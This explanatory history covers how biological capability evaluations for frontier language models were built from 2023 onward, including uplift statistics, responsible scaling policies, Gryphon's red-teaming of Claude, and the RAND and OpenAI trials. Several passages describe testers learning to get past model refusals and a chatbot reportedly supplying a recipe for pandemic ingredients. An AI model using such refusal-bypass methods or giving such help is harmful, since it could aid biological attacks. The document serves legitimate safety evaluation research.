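# Building Biological Capability Evaluations for Frontier Language Models: The Early History

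## What a biological capability evaluation measures

A biological capability evaluation tests what a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do in biology. Its purpose is to find out whether the model could help someone cause serious harm. Testers are mostly concerned about a deliberate attack with a disease-causing agent. Biologists, consultancies, non-profits and AI companies began building these tests in 2023, and AI companies now use the results when deciding what protections a new model needs.

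*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes what a model is able to do from its propensity, meaning whether it would tend to put that ability to harmful use. A capability evaluation measures only the ability, not how the model usually behaves with customers or what happens in the world afterwards.

### Knowledge, uplift and risk

People discussing these tests often conflate the claims that a model knows something, that it makes a person more successful, and that it raises the risk of an attack. They regularly treat evidence for one claim as evidence for another.

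A model's knowledge is the easiest thing to test. Testers write a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring rule, and run it on one model after another. A score means little by itself, so they also look for a human baseline, the score of specified people on the same test under stated conditions. The conditions matter because an expert with two hours and a search engine may score differently from one who answers from memory. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research organisation Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) counted the tests that companies had reported with their recent models. Benchmarks made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's.

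A model that answers well may still be no help. The person might have found the same answer with a search engine, not have known what to ask, or have followed a wrong answer without noticing. Uplift is therefore a separate quantity, defined as how much better people do at a task with a model than with the resources they already had, such as the internet. Measuring it requires an uplift trial, an experiment that compares people who have a model with people who do not. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, ran one because rising benchmark scores had left it unclear whether novices did better with a model than with the internet alone.

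Even an uplift trial can leave out laboratory work. Much of practical biology is tacit knowledge, which people rarely write down, and some of it is manual skill. For this reason, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift from "real uplift", where a beginner becomes able to do a complex technical task competently. Its pilot study took place in a wet lab, where people handle biological material. All participants attempted a complex procedure common in biological research, some with ChatGPT o1 and the internet and others with the internet only.

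Risk is a bigger thing again. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, write expected harm as a product:

expected harm per year = number of attempts × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They calculate this with and without AI, and the difference is the harm that AI adds. An uplift trial provides evidence about the middle term, the chance of success, and usually about only a small part of it. No trial measures how many people would try. If a model doubles the chance of success, expected harm doubles only if the other two terms stay the same. It more than doubles if the model also draws in people who would never have tried, and it may barely change if the company lets only vetted laboratories use the model. Anterola and colleagues account for access with an exposure multiplier, which is 1 for a model that anyone can use through a public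 interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and possibly more than 1 for a model that people can download, because they can then remove its safety training. When they applied the method to biology, they concluded that the evidence was too limited to support any number.

### Uplift in numbers

In an invented trial with 50 people, half have the internet and the other half have the internet and a model. Without the model, 5 of 25 people (20%) succeed at the task, compared with 8 of 25 (32%) with it. The uplift is 12 percentage points as a difference, or 1.6 as a ratio.

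The ratio between two success rates and the difference between them can leave very different impressions. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% are both doublings, but the first is one extra success per hundred people and the second is forty. The ratio also has a ceiling that depends on the starting point. If a quarter of people succeed unaided, no model can make a group more than four times as successful. The ratio is easier to use in the harm formula, though, since a chance of success 1.6 times as high makes expected harm 1.6 times as high, other things equal. Readers need both figures or, better still, the raw counts.

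The counts differ by three people, and chance in who was assigned to which group could easily produce that difference. A confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this chance creates. For this trial, the 95% interval runs from roughly −12 to +36 percentage points for the difference, and from about 0.6 to 4.2 for the ratio. "95%" means that if researchers repeated the trial many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true difference. In practice, the interval can be read as the range of true effects that are reasonably compatible with the data.

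The invented trial is compatible with a model that makes people somewhat worse at the task, one that has no effect, and one that raises success from 20% to more than half. It gives good grounds for doubting an effect of 50 points, but it does not show whether the model gives uplift. Concluding that the model gives no uplift is the more tempting mistake, because summaries often report a result whose interval includes zero as "no significant effect", which many readers take to mean "no effect". The best single estimate is still 12 points, which would matter a great deal if it were true.

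A larger trial would narrow the interval. With 250 people in each group and the same success rates, it would run from about 4 to 20 percentage points and exclude zero. A trial needs roughly 200 people per group, a large number for a laboratory study, to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true rise from 20% to 32%. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* concludes that future studies should focus more on how a model helps and less on statistical significance. That is sensible advice for small trials, but a company deciding whether to release a model also needs some idea of how much the model helps.

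Computer-based tasks are easier to run at scale. Zhang and colleagues found that, across eight sets of biology tasks, novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The whole interval is well above 1, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. But the interval accounts only for chance, not for whether the participants resemble the people one worries about or whether the tasks have much to do with a real attempt.

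### One step in a long project

Making a biological weapon takes many steps, and most tests cover only one of them. Suppose a project has five steps and a person has a 50% chance of completing each one. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

| Chance at each step | Chance for the whole project |
|---|---|
| All five at 50% | about 3% |
| One at 90%, four at 50% | about 6% |
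| All five at 60% | about 8% |
| All five at 90% | about 59% |

A trial of only the improved step would show an uplift of 40 percentage points, but the chance of completing the whole project rises by less than 3. A model that helps slightly at every step raises that chance more, even though it would look unimpressive in a test of any single step. If the chance of success at one step is near zero, for example because the person has no laboratory, help with the other four changes the overall chance very little.

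The calculation assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that someone who manages one step is no more likely than anyone else to manage the next. This is probably wrong. If half of all people who try were competent at every step and the other half at none, each step tested by itself would still show 50%, but the whole project would succeed half the time, sixteen times as often as under independence. Anterola and colleagues define each stage's probability as the chance of success given that all earlier stages have succeeded, which makes the multiplication exact, but testing each step on different participants does not measure those probabilities. The calculation also allows only one try per step. Allowing three raises the original 3% to 51%.

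Existing tests cover the steps unevenly. According to Anterola and colleagues, most concern the early stages, where the obstacle is mainly information, and parts of the laboratory work, while the late stages, which are mostly physical, have no agreed tests for AI help. Help with one kind of work also does not imply help with another. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) reports a chemistry case in which the tested model gave no scientific uplift, but one measure of its operational help came close to the level that the framework treats as material. Evaluators therefore usually use a set of tests. Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, explained that his team at SecureBio, a group that builds evaluations for AI companies, designs each test to measure one specific capability and then assembles a suite that covers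 one route to harm.

Every test in such a suite is a proxy, a safer or easier task that testers measure in place of the dangerous one. Proxies can err in both directions. Ho and Berg point out that a laboratory trial may overstate uplift if the substitute task is too simple or if the organisers supply equipment that a real attacker would have to find. It may also understate uplift because participants have less time and determination than a real attacker.

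Because these evaluations rely on proxies, it is much easier to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability than to show that it has one. If a model fails at something that any real attempt would require, it is probably not much help with the attempt. If it passes, the attempt could still fail for many other reasons. Ho and Berg accordingly describe low benchmark scores as a good sign and high ones as "highly ambiguous". By June 2025 most of the public multiple-choice tests had reached saturation, meaning that models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Reassuringly low scores were becoming rare, and no equally clear evidence had replaced them.

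### Why AI companies wanted tests

The demand for these evaluations came from what ARC Evals, an evaluation group later renamed METR, called responsible scaling policies. The group was advising companies on them in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes a policy in which a developer states in advance what level of dangerous ability its present safeguards can handle, and commits to stop releasing or enlarging models beyond that level until the safeguards improve. Bioweapons were the first worked example. The level at which stronger safeguards are required is called a capability threshold.

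Anthropic (2023) published the first such policy from a major AI company on 19 September, crediting Paul Christiano and ARC Evals with the framework. The policy based its "AI safety levels" on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would reach the third level if access to it substantially increased the risk of deliberate catastrophe, and Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release if it did not have the matching safeguards ready. Around the time of the UK's AI Safety Summit that autumn, Anthropic explained the need for frequent testing by imagining a car industry in which any new car model might spontaneously develop a dangerous power.

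OpenAI followed on 18 December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which has four levels of risk, from low to critical. A model would count as "high" if it allowed an expert to develop a new kind of threat, or if it gave meaningful help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course in biology. OpenAI would release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (May 2024) likewise has one threshold for amateurs who work with known threats and another for experts who develop new ones.

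A commitment like this is useful only if someone can tell when a model has reached the threshold. "We really need to have science," Aleksander Madry, OpenAI's head of preparedness, said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023). The policies contained little science. They relied on words like "substantially", "meaningfully" and "significantly", and set no passing score for any biological test. OpenAI's framework did sketch a possible result, in which professionals with doctorates, and separately undergraduates, attempt a written task with a search engine alone or with a search engine and GPT, but it had the letter X in place of the success rates.

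Two decisions about measurement in these early documents have shaped the tests ever since. The first was what to compare a model against. Anthropic measured the risk a model added beyond search engines and textbooks. It left other companies' language models out of the baseline because otherwise each company could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a rival's. Anterola and colleagues quote OpenAI's 2025 wording, which sets the baseline as the tools available in 2021. The choice of baseline matters more every year, because a search page may now open with an AI-written answer, which gives even an "internet only" group some AI help.

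The other decision was to test what a model could do at its best. This requires elicitation, which means using prompts, tools, training or skilled users to get the model's best performance. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when prompted to reason step by step. Testers may also need to turn the model into an agent by giving it tools and letting it work through many steps by itself. Refusals can also distort results, because a question the model declines to answer and a question it can't answer both score zero. Anthropic therefore counted a model as dangerous if further work costing less than 1% of its training could bring the ability out, reasoning that a thief could remove the safety training for about that price. OpenAI planned to run its evaluations on versions without safeguards, which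 show what a thief would get, and again on versions with them, which show what a customer can get.

### Testing for an ability that no model has

All three companies wrote their policies before they believed the danger had arrived. Google DeepMind (2024) described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". OpenAI wanted the science in place "ahead of the first time it becomes necessary". Anthropic spoke of "building the airplane while flying it". This order is right, since a test that arrives after the ability is too late to trigger anything. But in 2023 no model had the ability, so nobody could check whether a test would detect it. When every existing model scores near zero, the results can't distinguish a well-made test from a useless one.

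The companies' main remedy was a margin of safety. Anthropic undertook to test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts improvements in method, and also every three months. It aimed for its tests to give warning a sixfold increase in effective compute before a model became dangerous. Google's framework has a similar buffer. But nobody can set a warning at a known distance from a level of ability that no model has reached, and Shevlane and colleagues warn that some abilities appear only at larger scale. They recommend tests with a wide range of difficulty, so that scores start to rise early and researchers can track progress toward the dangerous level.

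Another partial check is to compare human experts with beginners. If trained virologists pass a test and beginners fail it, the scores at least vary with the skill in question. But a model with an expert's score may still lack the rest of an expert's competence, since it may have reached that score in a way no person would.

Outside scrutiny would help, but it is unusually difficult in biology because publishing test questions can be an information hazard, a harm that comes from making true information public. Shevlane and colleagues note that others could train models on a published set of dangerous questions, and that questions stop measuring anything once they leak into training data, so they suggest keeping some tests private. But private tests leave outsiders with little to examine. Ho and Berg found most unpublished evaluations so thinly described that they had to take the companies'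 word for the results, and some of the missing details did not look hazardous to them.

METR wanted tests that reliably caught early warning signs without constant false alarms, and wrote that it was "not assured" that anyone could build them. Anthropic described its planned biological tests as a more systematic version of its earlier work, in which biosecurity experts questioned its model.

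## Gryphon Scientific's expert questioning of Claude, 2023

The experts came from Gryphon Scientific, a small consultancy outside Washington that had worked on health, safety and security since 2005. Its head, Rocco Casagrande, was a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector. He described the work to a Senate forum that December in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023). Anthropic had asked the firm to red-team its models, that is, to probe them as an adversary would to find out what harm they could do. Gryphon had been working with model developers since February. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Rush, 2023), by the firm's chief scientific officer, listed three leading developers, the US government and a G7 government as clients by October.

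Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes more than 150 hours of work over six months. The experts and the company first agreed on what information would be dangerous, how someone would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the answers would have to be to matter. The experts then talked with the model through a private interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools that ran on the public product, and they learned to get past the model's refusals. An ordinary customer would therefore have got less out of the model.

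### Several dozen questions, ten times each

Gryphon's staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote a rubric of several dozen questions. The questions covered the whole pathway to a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to planning an attack, and each addressed a gap in knowledge that might stop someone. This breadth was a strength because a test of a single step would miss a model that helps a little at every step.

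A language model chooses its words partly at random, so its answer to the same question can be right one time and wrong the next. The team therefore asked every question at least ten times. Casagrande reported that the models often made mistakes or invented things, but that they answered almost every question accurately at least sometimes, and a few critical ones nearly always. A colleague of his who had done postdoctoral research on a dangerous virus judged that the models could troubleshoot common problems with it at a postdoctoral level.

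"At least sometimes" is an easy standard to meet in ten tries. If a model is right 30% of the time and each try is independent, testers will see at least one right answer about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Even if it is right only 10% of the time, they will see one about 65% of the time. Ten tries are good for discovering that an ability exists, but too few to measure it accurately. Three right answers out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from about 7% to 65%.

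The result for the whole rubric is more informative than the result for any one question. A model with the same accuracy on every question would need to be right about 26% of the time to get 95% of the questions right at least once in ten tries. Real accuracy must have varied a good deal across questions. Anthropic wrote that expert-level answers were infrequent in most of the areas it studied but frequent in others.

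### Why "sometimes right" may not help a novice

The testers knew which answers were right. A novice who asks the same question ten times might get three good answers but couldn't tell which they were. Anthropic noted that causing harm often requires stringing together many accurate pieces of information, which makes the difference between an expert and a novice user very large. The table shows a hypothetical project with ten questions that all need right answers. One user takes the first answer each time. The other asks each question ten times and recognises the right answer if it appears.

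| Accuracy on each try | Right at least once in ten tries | All ten questions right, taking the first answer | All ten questions right, recognising the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | almost 0% | 1.4% |
| 30% | 97% | 0.0006% | 75% |
| 60% | 99.99% | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| 90% | almost 100% | 35% | almost 100% |

At 30% accuracy the same model is useless to one of them and very useful to the other.

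The calculation underestimates the novice's chances in some ways. Not every wrong answer ruins a project, and people can ask for a second opinion or test an answer themselves. A novice could also ask the model repeatedly and take the most common answer. This works if the wrong answers are scattered, because a right answer given three times in ten will then appear more often than any single wrong one. It fails if the model gives the same wrong answer more often than the right one, and nobody can tell from the answers alone which is the case.

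In *Large Language Models and Biological Misuse* (2025), Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), used answers from Gryphon's questioning to distinguish nonsensical errors, which a reader can often spot, from misleading ones, which could fool even a knowledgeable adversary. He added that few users are competent enough to correct for bad answers.

So the person who gains most from an unreliable model is probably someone with intermediate expertise, who could not have produced the answer but can recognize a good one. This complicates Casagrande's finding that the models could help experienced scientists with the parts of an attack in which they have no formal training. In those parts, experienced scientists would have the same trouble as novices in checking the model's answers.

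### The simulated earlier versions

With the developers' help, Gryphon also tested versions of the models that simulated performance from several months or a year earlier. The team asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, and Casagrande reported that the earlier versions were "significantly less able" to answer them.

At 30% accuracy, the 95% interval around a score from ten tries is tens of percentage points wide, while the interval from 10,000 tries extends less than one point either side. This precision let the comparison show changes in scores between models, which a single round of questioning could not do. Nobody in 2023 could say what score on the rubric would be dangerous, but measuring change does not require knowing that threshold. Scores that rise from one generation of models to the next also suggest that the test is responding to some real difference between them.

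The word "significantly" is hard to interpret because, with 10,000 tries for each version, even a gap of about 1.3 percentage points is statistically significant. The real gap was presumably much larger, since Casagrande thought a study a year earlier would have found models that did not understand scientific concepts. But he gave no scores, and a rise from 28% to 30% would have very different implications from a rise from 3% to 30%.

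Repetition also reduces only one kind of uncertainty. Asking a dozen questions 10,000 times shows almost exactly how a model does on those questions. It gives much less information about how the model would do on the hundreds of others the team might have asked, because for that purpose the sample size is still about a dozen.

If the team put each question to each version 10,000 times, it had more than 120,000 answers per version to mark. An expert who spent one minute on each would need 2,000 hours, and the whole project with Anthropic took a little over 150, so software must have marked most of them. Anthropic said that an important aim was to turn expert knowledge into automated tests, but an automated marker may give a high score to an answer that contains the expected terms when an expert would notice that the advice was wrong.

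It is also unclear how the developers simulated a model from a year before. Anthropic mentioned signs that its models became more capable as they got larger, so the developers may have used smaller models in place of older ones. If so, the test measured the effect of size, and the dates depend on an assumption about how model size had grown over time. The experts had also learned how to question the current model, and if their wording suited it better than it suited earlier models, the comparison would exaggerate the improvement.

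These doubts don't make it likely that the direction was wrong. Language models were improving quickly at almost everything, so it would have been odd if biology were an exception.

### What the trend could predict

Based on the comparison, Casagrande predicted that the next generation of models, which might arrive "as soon as next year", would be less likely to make the mistakes of 2023. He thought his team had happened to look at an unusual time. A year earlier, the team would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and a year later "models that could truly aid misuse might already be available".

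Anthropic's chief executive had already made a similar argument but given a later date. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Senate subcommittee in July that models could fill in some of the difficult steps "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that they would fill in all the missing pieces within two to three years if nobody added safeguards.

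The backward-looking half of Casagrande's argument is the stronger one. If models from a year earlier would have produced a reassuring result, then a reassuring result goes out of date within about a year. This is a good reason to test repeatedly, and it assumes only that models will keep improving.

The forward-looking half is harder to support from the data. If accuracy was 10% a year ago and is 30% today (both numbers are invented), another 20-point gain would bring it to 50% next year. It would reach 62% if the odds of a right answer grew by the same factor as before, and 90% if accuracy tripled again. For the novice in the table, who needs ten right first answers in a row, the chance of success would be about one in a thousand, one in a hundred or one in three, respectively. Two measurements can't show which of these forecasts is right, or rule out that the remaining questions are the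 hard ones and progress will slow.

Even a perfect forecast of a model's accuracy would not show how much danger its answers pose. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, objected to inferring one from the other in Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023). She said that people assume technologies develop linearly and forget the difficulties of those who have to use them. In her research, each stage of a weapons programme had needed different specialists with hands-on experience. The accuracy trend doesn't show whether most people are stopped by missing information or by a lack of laboratory skill. A rise from 30% to 100% would matter enormously in the first case but could leave the danger much as it was in the second.

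Later evidence suggests that Casagrande was right about where models were heading but expected the danger too soon. In a 2025 account of its testing, Anthropic reported a small experiment in which its latest model gave novices some uplift in planning, but even the best plan made with the model contained critical mistakes that would have led to failure. In May of that year Esvelt, who is among the most worried people in the field, described current models as only a limited help to most malicious actors and expected substantial uplift in one to three years. Amodei had said two to three years in July 2023, so the danger had come only a little closer in almost two years. It would still be unfair to count either Casagrande's or Amodei's forecast as a plain failure, because both men were forecasting a risk, and Amodei's warning was about models without safeguards, which companies were adding throughout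 this period.

### The box at the White House

Officials had started paying attention before any of these results were public. In April 2023, about two months after Gryphon began work, Casagrande carried a small black box into the Eisenhower Executive Office Building, next to the West Wing. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest Security Obsession* (2024) reports that the box held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could start a pandemic if assembled correctly. A chatbot had supplied the recipe. Casagrande called the demonstration a stunt, according to Bloomberg's *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* (2024).

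Accounts of this often-cited event differ on who asked which chatbot. In Bloomberg's account, the chatbot was Claude, and Casagrande turned to Esvelt to buy the synthetic DNA. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article, reports that Esvelt questioned ChatGPT and packed the box for a colleague to deliver.

In *Biological weapons from AI?*, a working chemist who had read Bloomberg's article thought it was easy to fool non-scientists and that Casagrande might as well have brought a raw steak (Chemjobber, 2024). That is too dismissive, because the right DNA is a necessary ingredient and the team had apparently obtained it without much trouble. But the materials were not infectious without skilled laboratory work, and the buyer was a professional genetic engineer who could surely have worked out what to order without a chatbot.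 The box was good evidence about how easily a scientist could buy DNA, but weak evidence about what a chatbot adds, because it was a single success, chosen for display, by people who did not need the help.

### An hour in an MIT classroom

The box had not involved users without scientific training, but a paper from Esvelt's group that June did. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in an MIT course. Students and instructors, excluding anyone with graduate training in the sciences, formed three groups of three to four people. Each group had one hour, one computer and a choice of chatbots, including GPT-4 with a limit of 25 questions, to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. The paper rests on what each group reported at the end.

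The groups obtained relevant information about several stages of the process. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. They also conceded that chatbots could not yet reliably guide a non-expert through the whole process, and that in one case the models had missed an important requirement.

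The conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise showed. The methods section describes it as "a qualitative classroom exercise", without repeated prompts or detailed records. Every group had a chatbot, and the students could also use search engines on their own devices throughout, so nobody could tell afterwards what each tool had contributed. The students had also heard experts lecture on biological risk earlier in the course. Nobody tried any of the advice. The paper's authors judged it, and they were much better placed than the students to tell good advice from bad. The exercise shows that intelligent outsiders could quickly reach material that specialists recognised as relevant, but not whether they could have done so in the same hour with only a search engine.

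Both demonstrations were still persuasive, and they reached people whom a table of accuracy scores would not have. The exercise entered the policy debate through citations in other papers. Anthropic also briefed officials privately, and Amodei told the senators that all of those officials had found the results "disquieting". Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* reported the reaction to his testimony. In October President Biden signed an executive order on AI that called for, among other things, safeguards against the use of AI to engineer dangerous biological materials. Bloomberg's reporter described the early briefings as the start of a "massive undertaking" by the government, though the Covid-19 pandemic had already given officials a strong reason to care about biology. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the White House had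 as many as 30 people working on biological security by the end of Biden's term. The Trump administration cut that staff early in its second term, but by August 2026 was trying to strengthen the defences again.

### Results that outsiders could not check

The public had to take nearly all of this on trust. Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive and declined to tell Semafor more. *Propaganda or Science*, a pseudonymous blogger's essay from autumn 2023, examined the evidence behind a policy paper that cited both Anthropic and the MIT exercise. The blogger considered Anthropic's statements the best of that evidence but still a poor basis for policy, because nobody outside the company could see the data or learn what it meant by a "small" effect.

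An employee of SecureBio replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that people in the field often hold evidence that would be dangerous to share. The commenter admitted that someone who has misread a secret example is still wrong, and that secrecy makes the mistake harder to find. The blogger answered that an organisation seeking laws based on secret evidence must meet a higher standard than usual, and should explain its reasoning, say what would change its mind, and pay trusted critics to examine the work.

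The blogger has the stronger argument, mainly because much of the missing information was harmless. Anthropic and Gryphon could have published the number of questions, the marking rules, how often two experts agreed on a mark, and the average scores of the current and earlier versions without revealing any questions. Those figures would have answered most of the doubts about the trend. The case for keeping the questions and answers themselves secret is strong. Anthropic proposed that independent third parties with adequate security handle that material, which was sensible but did not help readers in 2023.

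### The missing search engine

*Propaganda or Science* raises a second objection, which would stand even if every transcript were public. The experts spent 150 hours with a model, and the blogger asked whether they had also spent 150 hours looking for the same information on the internet. Without that comparison, the study measured the model's knowledge but not its uplift, meaning how much more it helped than the internet would have.

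Amodei partly answered this when he told senators that some steps need knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". But models learn mostly from text that people have written, so the missing knowledge may be in a specialist journal or may follow from facts scattered across several sources. A model that gathers those facts could still save a novice months of work, but an experiment has to establish how much time it saves. Anthropic claimed more than the evidence supported when it wrote that models without safeguards could already speed up a bad actor compared with the internet alone, though it judged the effect small. Later in the same post, it listed a comparison with a search engine among the important experiments still to run.

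Casagrande told the forum that the questioning could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. He called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison "a major shortcoming of our work so far".

Starting with the rubric was still defensible, because there would have been little reason to pay for a comparison if the models had failed it. They did well enough to justify the more expensive experiment, and by December Gryphon had already joined RAND, a policy research organisation, in a first small trial comparing teams with and without a model.

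## The RAND and OpenAI attack-planning trials, 2023 to 2024

The trial by Gryphon and RAND included a comparison group, which the questioning of Claude had lacked. OpenAI ran a second trial soon afterwards, also with Gryphon's help. In both, the organisers randomly assigned people to use either the internet and a language model or the internet alone, then asked experts to grade what they wrote. Without random assignment, the most able or motivated people might have ended up with the model, and their own skill would have been mistaken for the model's help.

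Participants in both trials did written work and handled no biological material, so even a large effect would have shown only that a model improves planning.

### RAND's fifteen teams

For *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) organised 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from Gryphon, into teams of three. Twelve of the 15 teams, called "red cells", made up the main experiment. Each played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company, in one of four scenarios and wrote a plan for a biological attack. In each scenario, one red cell had only the internet, one had the internet and a model RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B. RAND did not name the models, which dated from summer 2023.

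The suggested red cell consisted of a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Teams had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. They could use only English-language material and could not use printed sources or the dark web. Teams with a model received a two-page introduction to using it, including advice on getting past refusals.

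Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert scored the plans alone, met the others for two days to debate the differences, and then gave a final score. RAND combined the biological and operational scores into a "viability" score by taking their geometric mean, the square root of the two multiplied together. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while a plan that scores 3 on both gets 3.0. This is a sensible way to score an attack plan, because a plan with unworkable biology would fail even with good logistics.

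RAND's interim report, published in October 2023, gave no result for the comparison. A RAND newsletter item about it, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), said that models could produce concerning text, but that it remained to be seen whether this went beyond what was already online. Some readers missed that caveat, and one trade-press article, *AI Ramps Up Threat of Low Cost Biological Weapons*, reported that RAND had found AI might make such weapons significantly easier for terrorists to develop. An alarming transcript can't support that claim without a comparison. In the final report, Mouton and colleagues judged that the worst outputs generally mirrored information available online.

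### No measurable change

The final report, published in January 2024, gives every team's scores. The intervals in this table are calculated from those scores. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large, in either direction, if the models had no effect.

| Score (1 to 9) | Internet only, 4 teams | Internet and a model, 8 teams | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
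| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | −0.22 | −1.2 to +0.8 | 0.64 |
| Biology | 4.13 | 3.38 | −0.75 | −2.6 to +1.1 | 0.37 |
| Operations | 3.06 | 3.38 | +0.31 | −0.5 to +1.1 | 0.41 |

Teams with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher on viability than teams with only the internet, and teams with LLM B scored 0.56 lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. No plan, with or without an LLM, scored in the range that RAND labelled satisfactory.

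With twelve teams, the trial could easily have failed to detect that a model was useful. Mouton and colleagues wrote that their sample could have detected a change of about one point in viability. One point is roughly the smallest observed difference that would have been statistically significant. But observed differences vary around the true effect, so a model that truly added one point would have produced a significant result only about half the time. A model would have had to add about 1.4 points to have a four-in-five chance of detection.

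The trial would have needed many more teams to detect small differences reliably. Mouton and colleagues estimated that detecting a difference of 0.22 points would take ten times as many teams. That is optimistic, since the usual formula gives about sixteen times as many for even a 50% chance of detecting it. There is little reason to look for a difference that small, but a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a half-point gain would still need roughly 80 teams, or 240 people working for up to 80 hours each.

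Much of the variation in scores came from differences in who was on each team. The red cells' viability scores ran from 1.98 to 5.11, and three extra teams, all with a model, widened the range. Two "crimson cells" with little knowledge of biology or language models scored 1.25 and 2.12. A "black cell" of people skilled at getting past refusals had the highest score, 5.24, but only four experts marked its plan, and the plan didn't go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Mouton and colleagues concluded that who was on a team probably mattered more than whether it had a model. That is plausible, but none of the extra teams had a counterpart without a model. The crimson cells were the trial's closest match to the novices people worry about most, but their low scores don't show whether a model helped them, since they might have done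 even worse without one.

RAND summarized its findings more confidently than these numbers justify. The report concludes that attack planning was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models of summer 2023. RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter item announcing the report, said the models "are not capable of helping to facilitate or plan such an attack". But the report concedes that its results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

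The chat logs and interviews support RAND's conclusion better than the scores do. The researchers found no output that gave a team critical information meaningfully more useful than what was on the internet. One team said its model saved time but provided nothing that wasn't in the literature. This is evidence against a large effect that the scores missed, but the researchers made the judgment knowing which teams had a model, and the models had their safeguards on.

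### Casagrande's different account

In his statement of December 2023, about seven weeks before the final report, Casagrande said of the same trial that teams with a model planned the operational side of an attack "significantly better", while the scientific side did not differ significantly. The final report, however, found no significant difference on either side. The operational gain was 0.31 points, with a p-value of 0.41.

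The closest match in the final report is the result for LLM A alone. Teams using it beat the internet-only teams on operations in three scenarios and tied in the fourth, with an average gain of 0.88 points. This was not significant either (p = 0.14, 95% interval about −0.5 to +2.3). Neither Casagrande nor RAND explained why his account differs from the report. He may have meant "significantly" in the everyday sense. He may also have seen scores from before the experts' discussion, or a different selection of teams. Adding the black cell to the eight red cells raises the operational gain to about 0.5 points, which is still not significant.

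Even the LLM A result may have little to do with help from the model. Mouton and colleagues pointed out that the study compared two models with the internet alone on two measures, and that one success in four comparisons could be luck. In one scenario, the LLM A team got the biology badly wrong, scoring 1.25, and turned its effort to operations, where its score of 4.50 may reflect the extra time it spent. Casagrande himself called the finding preliminary because there were so few teams, and the final figures should replace it.

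### OpenAI's hundred participants

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) appeared on 31 January, within days of RAND's final report. It tested individuals rather than teams. Half of the 100 participants were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each cohort to use both GPT-4 and the internet and the other half to use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. Participants in the internet-only groups could be disqualified for using a generative AI tool.

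Gryphon wrote five tasks, one for each stage from choosing an agent to releasing it. Every task concerned a different agent, so that nobody could combine the answers into a plan. Participants had one supervised session of up to five hours and typically finished in about three.

The experts who had access to a model used a research-only version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions without refusing. They worked at a secure site, without their phones. The students used the standard version, which was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the two cohorts differed in both expertise and model. The trial therefore can't separate the effects of expertise from those of the model.

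A virologist from Gryphon marked each answer from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation without knowing whether the participant had access to a model, and a second expert confirmed the marks. Accuracy measured whether the answer had the key steps, completeness whether it had the details needed to carry them out, and innovation whether it had new approaches. OpenAI also recorded how long each task took and how hard participants found it.

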